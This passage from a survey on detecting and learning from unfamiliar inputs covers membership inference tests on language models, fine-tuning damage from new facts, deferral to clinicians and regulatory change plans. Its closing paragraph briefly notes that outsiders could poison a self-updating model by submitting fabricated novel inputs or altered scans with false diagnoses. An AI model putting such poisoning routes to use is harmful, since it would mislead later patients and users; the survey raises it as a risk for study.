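
A trigger based on the "unknown" feature would miss between 24% and 47% of these songs. Some of the misses may be titles that also appear in the training data, so the true miss rate could be lower.

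The feature can also react to unfamiliar spelling, as it did for "Michael Joordan", a misspelling of a player the model knows well. A more serious limitation is that a model can recognize a name without knowing a particular fact about the person. If Novak was already a well-known politician, the "known" feature may be active even though the model has no record of the election. Ferrando and colleagues found another feature that responds to uncertainty about the answer. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 73.2%.

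### Was the text in the training data?

Membership tests check whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest use the average loss over the text's T words or word pieces:

L(x) = −(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

A low loss means the model predicts the text well, possibly because it was trained on that text. But plain or repetitive text also has a low loss, even if it wasn't in the training data.

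In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested such methods on models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. In most settings, the methods barely did better than guessing. One reason is that the models train on an enormous amount of text but see each passage only a few times, so a single passage leaves little trace. Another is that texts inside and outside the collection are often very similar.

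Stronger tests compare the model with reference models trained with and without the text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied this approach to models of up to 1 billion parameters. They describe tests that avoid training reference models as brittle. For a much larger model, training copies to decide whether one news article is worth training on would take far more compute than training on the article.

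The choice of test texts can also inflate the scores. If the texts outside the training data are newer than those inside it, a detector can score well by reacting to recent names and dates. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) therefore has one version that matches the two groups for quality, period and vocabulary, and another that leaves them unmatched. A system looking for new facts could use recency, but it could get the same information more easily from a publication date.

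Membership tests work better on large collections. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) combined evidence from many paragraphs and succeeded on documents and collections of documents. For example, suppose the scores of paragraphs inside and outside the training data follow normal distributions whose means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation. AUROC for one paragraph is then only about 53%, but averaging the scores of 1,000 independent paragraphs from the same source raises it to about 99%. Such a test could indicate whether a whole archive is new to a model, but not whether a single fact in it is new.

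Even a perfect membership test would confuse several of the five cases. It would flag a known fact in a newly written sentence and pass an old article whose facts the model cannot recall. It would also pass an old article that calls Keller the current mayor.

### Choosing what to store or train on

The end date of a model's training data is a crude but useful novelty detector, because the model cannot have learned the result of a later event. *ALAS* (2025) describes an agent that updates a model with information from after that date. The agent researches a topic, writes questions and answers with cited sources, and fine-tunes the model on them. The date doesn't help find older facts that the model never learned.

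Other systems leave the model unchanged and decide what to write into an external memory. *SAGE* (2026) represents each memory as a direction in a mathematical space and estimates how densely existing memories surround a new one. It stores clearly new facts, skips clearly redundant ones, and sends only doubtful cases to a language model. The threshold for these decisions adjusts as the memory grows. Adding this redundancy check to an existing memory system eliminated 16% to 18% of the language-model calls for writing memories and changed answer quality by at most 0.5%. The small change suggests that few of the skipped writes mattered, but it does not directly measure how many new facts were missed.

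SAGE measures novelty relative to its memory, so it may store a fact that the model already learned in training. It may also have trouble detecting changed facts, since "Keller is mayor" and "Novak is mayor" are similar sentences. Sending doubtful cases to a language model may help detect the contradiction.

Surprise is another possible trigger for storage. *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (2026) measures prediction error in the features of a frozen network and stores a concept only when the error is high. The error separated known from novel inputs with an AUROC of 93% to 100%. *Surprise-Gated Memory for Live Speaker Diarization* (2026), which builds on that system, reports that the system's surprise signal also performed much better than the model's stated confidence. These results are for whole concepts, and a new fact about a familiar concept may be harder to detect.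 *D-MEM* (2026) combines surprise with an estimate of long-term usefulness, because a remark can be surprising without being worth keeping.

*In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) tries to detect contradictions explicitly, with classifiers that use signals from inside GPT-2 to sort facts into familiar, novel and conflicting. One signal is the gradient, which indicates how much training on a statement would change the weights. The gradient at the right word's output has a size of 0.01 if the model gives that word a probability of 0.99, and 0.98 if the probability is 0.02. Novel and conflicting statements can both have low probabilities, so the gradient's size alone may not separate them. The paper reports that distinguishing the three kinds is feasible, but it created its novel facts by replacing parts of known facts with fictitious details, whereas real news more often combines familiar names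 in new ways.

Separating new facts from changed ones also matters for choosing how to update a model. *MMKU-Bench* (2026) tests models that process images and text. Models given relevant documents with the question did significantly worse on changed facts than on unknown ones. Models that were instead trained on the new information generally learned changed facts more easily than unknown ones.

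## Fine-tuning a language model on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning continues a language model's training on a small set of chosen examples. It is the most direct way to teach a model a fact that a detector has flagged as unfamiliar, but it can damage the model's existing knowledge. Several researchers had conjectured that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to make things up, because it rewards answers the model has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by varying how many of the training facts were new to the model.

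### SliCK's four levels of knowledge

The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions about facts from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded a company. To find out which facts the model knew, they wrote ten prompts for each question, each with a different set of four worked examples. For each prompt they recorded 16 randomly sampled answers and one "greedy" answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next word. Their method, SliCK, uses these 170 answers to sort the facts.

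| Level | Rule | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers are right. | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right. | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but a sampled one is. | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right. | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

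SliCK tests recall, so a fact that the model has stored but never recalled also counts as Unknown. Such facts were probably hard to recall even after fine-tuning, since models fine-tuned on other facts answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. When Gekhman and colleagues used P(True), the self-assessment score described earlier, to flag the same share of facts, the fine-tuned model answered many more of the flagged questions correctly. SliCK's flagged set therefore included fewer facts that the model already knew, but the method required generating 170 answers per fact and more than 15 million for the whole study.

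### More unknown facts, more errors elsewhere

Each training set contained 6,142 facts, and the researchers varied the share of Unknown ones from none to all. The test questions were about other people and places, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned before fine-tuning. A drop in test accuracy therefore meant the model was wrongly answering questions it could have gotten right.

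The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the Unknown ones. Training continued for 50 passes, by which time the model reproduced every training answer. With equal numbers of known and Unknown facts, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8%.

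A linear formula described the pattern well. Let K be the number of known facts the model has learned to answer in training, as a share of the training set, and U the same share for Unknown facts. Then

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U.

In the half-and-half set, learning all the Unknown facts raises U from 0 to 0.5, which lowers the predicted accuracy by about 4 points. This matches the measured drop, as expected, because the researchers fitted the formula to these runs. On question types absent from the training set, the coefficient was −3.0, so each Unknown fact lowered accuracy less than half as much. Learning Unknown facts about where places are could still cause errors about who founded a company.

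Stopping training at the peak avoided nearly all the damage. At that point, removing the Unknown facts from the training set hardly changed test accuracy. But early stopping works mainly because the model has not yet learned the new facts, so it is little help to a system that flagged those facts in order to learn them.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answer to every Unknown training question with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Overall, it got 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong for the ordinary model at its peak. Further training no longer lowered accuracy on the questions it answered. This is a good use of a novelty flag if the aim is to make the model decline to answer, but again the model learns none of the new facts.

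### The best facts to train on

In a further test, each training set held facts from only one level. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training facts | All test questions, at the peak | All test questions, after 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

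After long training on Unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the HighlyKnown questions wrong. Facts the model recalled only some of the time were the most useful for training, because they improved its recall of other half-known facts. A trigger that selects the least familiar facts for training would therefore do the most harm to the model's other answers.

False triggers also do less harm here than in an image classifier. Training a language model on a fact it already gets right does almost no harm, and may help if the model gets it right only some of the time. The greater harm comes from training on facts that the detector correctly flags as unfamiliar.

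These results come from one model and short questions with short answers. Gekhman and colleagues note that developers nevertheless applied the idea to Llama 3, matching Llama 3's fine-tuning examples to what it had learned in pre-training.

### How surprising words leak into other answers

Learning a single fact can also make a model repeat it in unrelated contexts. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, call this priming. They had a language model write 1,320 short texts, ranging from true statements to scrambled words, each ending in one of 12 keywords. One text claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

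The priming score compares the keyword's probability before and after training in other contexts on the same theme:

S = average over contexts of [ P_after(keyword | context) / P_before(keyword | context) ].

Suppose training raises the probability of "vermilion" from 0.00002 to 0.01 for sand and from 0.0001 to 0.02 for polluted water. The ratios are 500 and 200, so S, their average, is 350. The model would still rarely give the word in either context, so a high S does not always mean a wrong answer. In some of the researchers' examples, however, the keyword replaced an answer the model had been confident about.

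The researchers trained on each text separately, substituting it for one of the eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches. They took eight measurements before training, including the text's length and the model's overall loss on it. The best predictor of priming, in which a text's keyword leaks into other answers, was the keyword's probability in its own sentence. Keywords with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 leaked into other answers, while those above it leaked little. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Presenting a text three times, 20 batches apart, was enough to produce the pattern.

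The keyword's probability is a novelty score, and here high novelty predicts harm. In the town election example, a model that had never connected Novak with the office might, after training, name Novak as the mayor of other towns. Leakage between unrelated themes, such as from colours to jobs, was much weaker.

The "stepping-stone" method, one of two remedies proposed by Sun and colleagues, rewrites a text so that the keyword is less surprising. For a text claiming that ripe bananas are vermilion, the rewritten version first describes a bright red-orange and then names the colour. On the 48 texts that had leaked most, the median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. Plain rewording reduced priming less. Because the stepping-stone rewriting kept the claim and changed mainly the keyword's probability, the result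 is also evidence that improbability causes the leakage.

The second remedy leaves the text unchanged and, after training, reverses the largest 8% of the changes to the model's parameters. In PaLM 2, this cut median priming by 96%, while memory of the text stayed largely intact and general text prediction didn't suffer. The researchers found the method by chance and cannot explain why it works. Other researchers who prune updates usually keep the largest changes.

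### Adding a fact and contradicting one

*In Praise of Stubbornness* measured the damage from two kinds of update separately. Its classifier distinguished familiar, novel and contradictory statements with 94.7% accuracy using signals from inside an ordinary GPT-2 model, and with 98.3% accuracy using only features of the model's output probabilities. Both figures are probably optimistic, because the novel statements contained invented names such as "Sylvan Myrthil".

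The researchers first trained GPT-2 on 2,000 facts, then on 1,000 new ones that contradicted none of them. Accuracy on the first 2,000 fell only to about 93%. It stayed above 98% when they updated only neurons that earlier training had used little, though the model then needed more neurons to learn the new facts.

The researchers next trained the model on 1,000 statements that contradicted the facts it had just learned. Accuracy on the 2,000 unrelated facts fell sharply, whichever neurons they allowed to change. According to the paper, it fell below 60% with only 10 to 100 contradictions. Two larger models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, showed the same tendency. The damage does not seem to come only from longer training. Contradictory facts took about twice as many passes to learn, but the damage also appeared with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, when both kinds of update had the same training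 settings.

Triggers based on uncertainty fail to flag a confident but outdated answer such as "Keller". Training the model on the news about Novak anyway produces the more destructive kind of update. A trigger therefore needs to compare the new statement with the model's current answer as well as measure the model's uncertainty.

It is uncertain how far the result applies to current models. All three models are small and old by today's standards, and both the protected and the contradicted facts were short statements that the model had recently learned. *MMKU-Bench*, which tested other kinds of model, also found the opposite difference in learning speed, though how easily a model learns new facts does not show how much of its unrelated knowledge survives.

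### Is unfamiliarity itself the cause?

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2024 experiment on newer models. They found the same damage but explained it differently. They trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on other HighlyKnown facts peaked at 93% and then fell to 78%. Without the Unknown facts, it ended at 96%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters ended at 85% to 86%, compared with 95% to 97% without the Unknown facts. These two models lost more on MaybeKnown facts, about 18 to 19 points.

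Leaving out unknown facts and training only on HighlyKnown ones also reduced accuracy. The smallest model's accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts fell from about 15% to 5%, compared with about 14% after training on the mixed set.

Gekhman and colleagues suggested that the model learns a habit of answering without a basis. If so, any unknown fact should do similar harm. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country at random. Some names recombined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They made two more sets by replacing one or two parts of a recombined name with parts of identifiers. The table shows the results for 10,000 new facts of each kind. Similarity is the cosine between the model's internal representations of the new names and of real cities, measured before training.

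| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Forgetting, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Recombined, two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Recombined, one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Recombined from real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million new facts, recombined names caused 39 points of forgetting, while random identifiers caused at most 4. The model fully learned the new facts in both cases, so neither a general habit of guessing nor a lack of space easily explains the difference.

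Kaplan and colleagues explain it by treating the model as a memory that links a key, its representation of a name, to an answer. Training on a new fact changes the score of an answer y for an old name by

change = η × (push towards or away from y) × (k_new · k_old),

where η is the learning rate and the last term is the overlap of the two keys. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes "Milan" towards Greece. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy only if the accumulated pushes exceed Italy's original lead. This is why forgetting can rise about fivefold in the table while similarity rises by little more than half. It also fits the heavier losses on MaybeKnown facts, where the right answer has a smaller lead. The theory predicts which facts do more harm, without predicting how much.

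Fine-tuning therefore does the most harm when the new facts are about things that resemble what the model already knows, as most news is, rather than when the facts are the most unfamiliar. A random identifier looks stranger than "Bergadena", yet learning about it does almost no harm. The more harmful facts are also likely to be the hardest to detect by the name alone, as with the raccoon dog among foxes.

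Forgetting was between 38 and 41 points whether the researchers paired the recombined names with real countries, invented ones or random labels. The small effect of the answers seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding, but the two studies measured different things. Kaplan and colleagues counted old answers that the model now got wrong, while Sun and colleagues' priming score can rise a hundredfold before the leaked word becomes the model's most likely answer. The experiment with invented places also doesn't completely rule out the habit of guessing. It used only one type of question, so it can't explain why the 2024 study found errors on types that were absent from training.

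### Training with less damage

The same paper tested a remedy called self-distillation, which penalizes the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself. The researchers trained the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy. Training on all the facts then minimized

L = L_task + λ × KL(copy ‖ model),

where L_task is the ordinary training loss, λ is a weight, set to 1, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the copy gives Italy 0.9 and Greece 0.1 while the model gives each 0.5, the penalty is 0.37. If they agree, it is zero.

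| Method | New facts learned, % | Accuracy on other known facts, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| LoRA | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| Self-distillation | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Training only the attention layers | 1.0 | 93.1 |

Self-distillation removed most of the damage while the model learned nearly as many new facts. Training only the attention layers, which combine information from different words, protected old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. This method suits a developer who wants to change a model's style. On Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by 7.4 points from its peak, and self-distillation lowered it by 1.7. These figures come from only 229 test questions, so each question counts for about 0.4 points.

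With this method, a system could train on many correctly flagged new facts with acceptable side effects. Facts that contradict what the model already learned may be harder, because a frozen copy that assigns high probability to the old answer about Keller would pull the model back towards that answer. Kaplan and colleagues did not test updates that deliberately reverse a known fact.

### Storing the fact outside the weights

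Instead of fine-tuning on an unfamiliar fact, a system can store it in an external memory and add it to the prompt when a question calls for it. The weights stay the same, so the model forgets nothing. If the detector flags a fact the model already knows, the memory only gains a redundant entry. Deleting a wrong entry is also easier than removing a single fact from the weights.

Sun and colleagues compared leakage after training with leakage from text in the prompt. They put each of their 1,320 texts in the prompt, told the model to accept it as true, and then gave it the same test contexts. The link between a keyword's improbability and its leakage was much weaker than after training, though it remained visible for some keywords, such as "electrician". They also told the model that the story had many strange consequences, which may have encouraged leakage, so an ordinary note might cause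 less. The comparison does not show how reliably a model uses a stored fact when it should.

The main weakness of external storage is reliability. The system has to find the right entry, and the model has to use it instead of its own memory. Gekhman and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which language models handled new knowledge in their prompts poorly. The *MMKU-Bench* results with supplied documents showed that contradictions are a problem for external storage too, although a failure affects only the current question and leaves unrelated facts intact.

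*In Praise of Stubbornness* recommends keeping both the old and the new fact, with their context, much as people remember that Pluto used to count as a planet. This is simple with an external memory. The model can use an entry stating that Novak succeeded Keller as mayor in September 2026 to answer questions about either period. The entry also explains why the model's own answer is out of date, which "Novak is mayor" alone would not.

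## Learn, hand over or refuse: the case of medical AI

Engineers can delete a wrong entry from a language model's external memory, but a wrong diagnosis may harm a patient before anyone notices. A medical system therefore has to respond well to an unfamiliar scan straight away, even if it never learns from that scan.

Suppose a system classifies chest X-rays as "normal", "pneumonia", "fluid around the lungs" or "enlarged heart". It receives a scan of a patient with a rare fungal infection that was absent from its training data. The infection looks rather like pneumonia, but the scan's novelty score is just above the threshold. The system has five possible responses.

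| Response | Effect on the patient | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer anyway | The report says "pneumonia", and treatment may be wrong. | None |
| Refuse | The patient waits for an ordinary reading or a new scan. | None |
| Pass to a clinician | A radiologist reads the scan that evening. | None, unless somebody keeps the diagnosis for training |
| Store for later review | None | The scan joins a buffer of possible training examples. |
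| Update at once | None | The model changes on the strength of this scan. |

For each scan, the system must choose between answering, refusing and handing over, because the patient needs one of these now. Storing the scan and updating the model affect only later patients, so the system can hand a scan over and also store it.

### Costs and purity

Let q be the probability that a flagged scan shows a disease absent from the training data. Averaged over all flagged scans, q is the purity of the flagged set. The following costs are invented. A wrong diagnosis costs 50 units and a radiologist's time costs 4. The model is always wrong about new diseases, and wrong about 8% of the familiar scans that the detector flags. The radiologist is wrong about 20% of new diseases and 2% of familiar ones. The delay after a refusal costs 20 for a new disease and 6 for a familiar one. The expected costs are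 then

answer = 50 × (q + 0.08(1 − q)) = 4 + 46q

hand over = 4 + 50 × (0.2q + 0.02(1 − q)) = 5 + 9q

refuse = 20q + 6(1 − q) = 6 + 14q.

Handing over is better than answering when q exceeds 2.7%. If no radiologist is on duty, refusing is better than answering when q exceeds 6.25%.

For the decision to learn, suppose an immediate update brings a benefit of 30 if the disease is new. If the scan is familiar, the update creates a false class that misleads later diagnoses, at a cost of 20. Storing the scan costs 2 for a later review, which catches the familiar scans, and brings a benefit of 25 if the disease is new, since the model learns it later. The net benefits are

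update = 30q − 20(1 − q) = 50q − 20

store = 25q − 2.

| Purity | Cost: answer | Cost: hand over | Cost: refuse | Benefit: store | Benefit: update | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9 | 5.2 | 6.3 | −1.5 | −19.0 | Answer, learn nothing |
| 10% | 8.6 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 0.5 | −15.0 | Hand over and store |
| 50% | 27.0 | 9.5 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 5.0 | Hand over and store |
| 80% | 40.8 | 12.2 | 17.2 | 18.0 | 20.0 | Hand over and update |

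Purity must be above 72% for updating at once to be better than storing the scan. The forest camera's detector reached a purity of 10.8% when 1% of inputs were novel. With the same detection rate, it would need a false-trigger rate of about 0.24%, instead of 5%, to reach 72%. Purity is an average over all flagged scans, so a scan that scores far above the detector's threshold may justify a different response from one just above it. If a radiologist reads the scan anyway, that reading can also serve as the review, so storing the scan adds almost no work.

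### Chow's rule and misplaced confidence

The theory of when a classifier should refuse goes back to a 1970 paper by Chow on the trade-off between accuracy and the rejection rate. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a refusal costs c. The expected cost of answering is the probability that the most likely class is wrong, so the system should refuse when

1 − max_y P(y | x) > c.

With c = 0.1, it answers only if it is at least 90% confident.

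Chow's rule works if the probabilities are right, but a classifier's probabilities cover only the classes on its list. Suppose the true probabilities for the evening's scan are 80% for a new disease, 19% for pneumonia and 1% for the other three answers together. A classifier without a "new disease" option divides all the probability among its four answers, so pneumonia gets 0.19/0.20 = 95%. The system then reports pneumonia, although the diagnosis is probably wrong.

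A selective classifier answers only some inputs, usually those on which it is confident. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) proves that when an unseen class is present, a cut-off on the largest softmax probability can give arbitrarily bad decisions. For instance, if four known diseases are equally likely, softmax gives each 25% whether the chance of a fifth, unknown disease is 1% or 90%.

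Their best possible rule has one term for hard familiar inputs and one for novel inputs. The system should refuse when

(1 − a − b) × (1 − max_y P_in(y | x)) + b × P_out(x) / P_in(x) > a.

Here a is the penalty for refusing a familiar input, b is the penalty for answering a novel one, and 1 − a − b is the penalty for misclassifying a familiar one. P_in and P_out are the distributions of familiar and novel inputs. If b is 0, the rule becomes a version of Chow's rule.

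With a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, consider three scans:

- A clear case of pneumonia has a confidence of 0.95 and a density ratio P_out/P_in of 0.05. It scores 0.045, so the system answers.
- A blurred case has a confidence of 0.70 and the same ratio. It scores 0.17, so the system refuses.
- The fungal infection has a confidence of 0.95 but a ratio of 0.5. It scores 0.225, so the system refuses despite its confidence.

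In practice nobody knows P_out, so Narasimhan and colleagues replaced the ratio with an existing novelty score. They tested the rule on a classifier trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs, with equal numbers of familiar and novel test images. They measured the area under a curve of errors against the share of inputs refused, where lower is better and answering a novel image counts three times as much as misclassifying a familiar one. SIRC is an earlier method that multiplies the two kinds of score instead of adding them.

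| Novel images | Softmax | SIRC | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal tissue | 0.218 | 0.161 | 0.149 |
| Plants and animals (iNaturalist) | 0.195 | 0.175 | 0.162 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 |
| ImageNet-O (hard novel objects) | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.378 |

The combined rule clearly improved results on five of the eight sets tested, including the medical one, but did worse than plain softmax on textures and ImageNet-O. The novelty score was weak on those two sets, and adding a weak score can make a decision worse. The medical tissue images are also an easy, far-OOD case.

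### Learning to defer

Chow's rule gives every refusal the same cost, although a radiologist may be excellent on some scans and poor on others. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed learning to defer, which means training a model to decide whether to answer or hand the case to a particular decision-maker. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule when every wrong answer costs the same. The system should defer when

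max_y P(y | x) ≤ P(expert is right | x).

If the model's confidence in its diagnosis is 85% and the radiologist is right about 92% of such scans, the system hands the scan to the radiologist. At the same confidence, it would give the model's diagnosis if the radiologist were right about only 80% of them.

Mozannar and Sontag train this behaviour by adding a "defer" output to the classifier and minimizing

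L = −log p_y − [expert was right] × log p_defer,

where p_y is the output for the correct diagnosis and the bracket is 1 or 0. The network always gains by raising p_y, but it gains from raising p_defer only on examples that the expert got right. All the outputs must add up to 1, so the two goals compete. With unlimited data, the 85% and 92% in the example would become outputs of 0.85/1.92 = 0.44 and 0.92/1.92 = 0.48. "Defer" is the larger, as the rule requires. The earlier loss from Madras and colleagues lacks this guarantee, and in one image test Mozannar and Sontag's version of it never deferred at all.

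They also tested their method with a simulated radiologist on CheXpert, a collection of over 224,000 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. In one version, the radiologist was correct on all scans that showed medical support devices and on 70% of the others. On five findings, the best AUROC of model and radiologist together was 1.6 to 4.3 points higher than with a method that estimated the confidence of each separately. This lead shrank when the researchers trained on intact scans but erased random rectangles from the test scans. Because the radiologist was simulated, the tests don't measure how real radiologists behave when a machine hands them only selected cases.

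An unfamiliar disease is harder for this approach because the system estimates the expert's accuracy from past decisions, and there are none for that disease. The system may still defer if the fungal infection resembles scans that are hard for the model, but otherwise it needs a separate novelty detector. Hospital staff also change, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses a setting in which the available experts vary.

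Handing cases over to an expert can make a system less fair even if the expert is fair. In a test on detecting offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.449 when the separate-confidence method combined them. A hospital would therefore have to compare error rates between patient groups for the combined system as well as for the model and the expert separately.

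### Which medical images are unfamiliar?

Medical tests of OOD detection use several kinds of unfamiliar image, and each calls for a different response. Some images are the wrong type for the system. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a system for fundus images, which show the back of the eye, that receives photographs of the outside of the eye or even chest X-rays. Refusing such images is the best response, because staff can easily supply the right one. The paper examines whether these cases need deep learning at all, since medical devices produce images with little variation in angle and lighting.

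*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) adapts the OpenOOD design to five collections of medical images and a set of COVID-19 images. Its far-OOD tests use images from a different collection. For near-OOD tests, it withholds some classes from training, such as every diseased example, and checks whether the detector flags them. The fungal infection is a near-OOD case that a clinician should see.

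The scanner can also change while the diseases stay the same. *CURE-OOD* (2026) tests models that predict how long patients will survive, separating familiar from unfamiliar CT scans by exposure time and X-ray tube current. Changes in these settings systematically shifted the model's outputs, which makes the unfamiliar scans easier to detect but gives no reason to create a new diagnosis.

A new scanner could also change which response is best. Suppose it raises the false-trigger rate from 5% to 30%, while 1% of scans show new diseases and the detector still catches 60% of them. Purity falls from 10.8% to 2.0%. The earlier formulas would then have the system answer flagged scans itself, but they assume that the model is wrong about 8% of flagged familiar scans. If the new scanner raises this to 15%, the expected loss from answering becomes 7.5 + 42.5q, and handing over has a lower expected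 loss at any purity q. The hospital therefore needs to measure the model's accuracy on scans from the new scanner as well as the detector's purity.

### What a device may learn after approval

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers update medical AI through a predetermined change control plan. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new marketing submission for each one. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), was issued in August and follows a December 2024 edition. Its recommendations do not bind manufacturers or FDA.

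A plan has three parts: a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, a method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The 2024 edition breaks the method down into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. According to the National Law Review, that edition covered both changes the software makes automatically, which it also calls "continuous learning", and changes that need human action. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the final guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

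Such a plan fits familiar diseases under new conditions better than it fits new diseases. A manufacturer can plan to retrain its four-answer system on pneumonia scans from a new scanner and set the accuracy that the updated model must reach. However, the manufacturer cannot describe a disease nobody has anticipated, and adding one would probably require a new submission. An automatic update would also have to follow the plan's validation method, so the system could not train on a flagged scan and then use the updated model unchecked.

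The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, as adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. If the provider defined a change in advance and documented it for the initial assessment, the change does not count as a "substantial modification" and so does not require a new assessment. The Act also requires developers to limit the risk that a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

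FDA is now considering medical devices that use generative AI, which are harder to describe in advance. It published a discussion paper on them in August 2026, with comments due by 19 October (FDA, 2026). According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), such a device may change through its prompts or retrieval method as well as its model. FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. The discussion paper sets no policy (National Law Review, 2026), but AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

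### The case for learning at once

In *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021) argue that a system should start learning by itself while in use, instead of waiting for engineers to retrain it. Their main example is a robot that greets hotel guests. When it sees an unfamiliar guest, it asks for his name, takes some pictures and learns to recognize him, so it can greet him by name the next time they meet. If the robot learned only through yearly updates, the guest would have gone home before it could recognize him.

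The system follows the same steps as other open-world learners, but before it responds, it also characterizes the novelty in terms of what it already knows. If the unfamiliar object is a person with luggage, the robot welcomes them as a new guest. It ignores a person without luggage. If the object moves but isn't a person, the robot alerts the staff and learns to recognize the object. If it can't characterize the object, it does nothing or reports to the staff.

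Liu and colleagues also want the system to assess the risk of each decision. They describe a chatbot that can't interpret the command to turn off the kitchen light. It offers the user a short list of possible meanings and learns from the user's choice. It limits the number of questions to avoid annoying people. If it can't identify which part of the command was unclear, it asks the user to rephrase instead of offering random options.

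These examples suit immediate learning because someone present can supply a reliable label and mistakes do little harm. The guest knows his own name, and the user knows which light to turn off. But a patient usually can't name the disease on the scan, and a laboratory may need days or weeks to confirm it. Characterization still helps in a hospital because a description such as "chest X-ray, unusual shadow in one lung" is enough to choose the right specialist, but it doesn't provide a diagnosis to train on.

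Liu and colleagues acknowledge several of the difficulties. They call it very dangerous for a self-driving car to learn by trial and error on the road. They also expect that a system will inevitably learn some things wrongly, and say it must be able to find and correct these mistakes. They note that researchers have done little work on this.

### How much evidence is one scan?

A single flag is weak evidence of a new disease, but handing the scan to a radiologist can strengthen that evidence. Suppose purity is 10% and the radiologist reports a disease outside the system's list. With the error rates used earlier, and assuming that every error confuses a new disease with a familiar one, the radiologist makes such a report for 80% of new diseases and 2% of familiar ones. The report therefore raises the odds that the disease is new from 1:9 to 40:9, a probability of 82%, which is above the 72%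 at which immediate updating became worthwhile in the example.

Even with a confirmed diagnosis, one scan can't show which of its features belong to the disease. If the patient also has a curved spine, the model may learn to associate the spine with the infection. Scans from several patients and machines would help to separate the two. The benefit of 30 assumed for an immediate update is therefore probably too high for one scan, and waiting for more cases wouldn't harm the first patient, since the radiologist has already dealt with that scan.

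### Novelty supplied on purpose

Learning from flagged inputs also gives outsiders some control over the training data, because they could alter the model by submitting images that look unfamiliar, without access to its training files. A hotel guest could give the robot another guest's name. Someone with access to a hospital's upload system could submit altered scans with a false diagnosis, so that the model later misreads real patients' scans.

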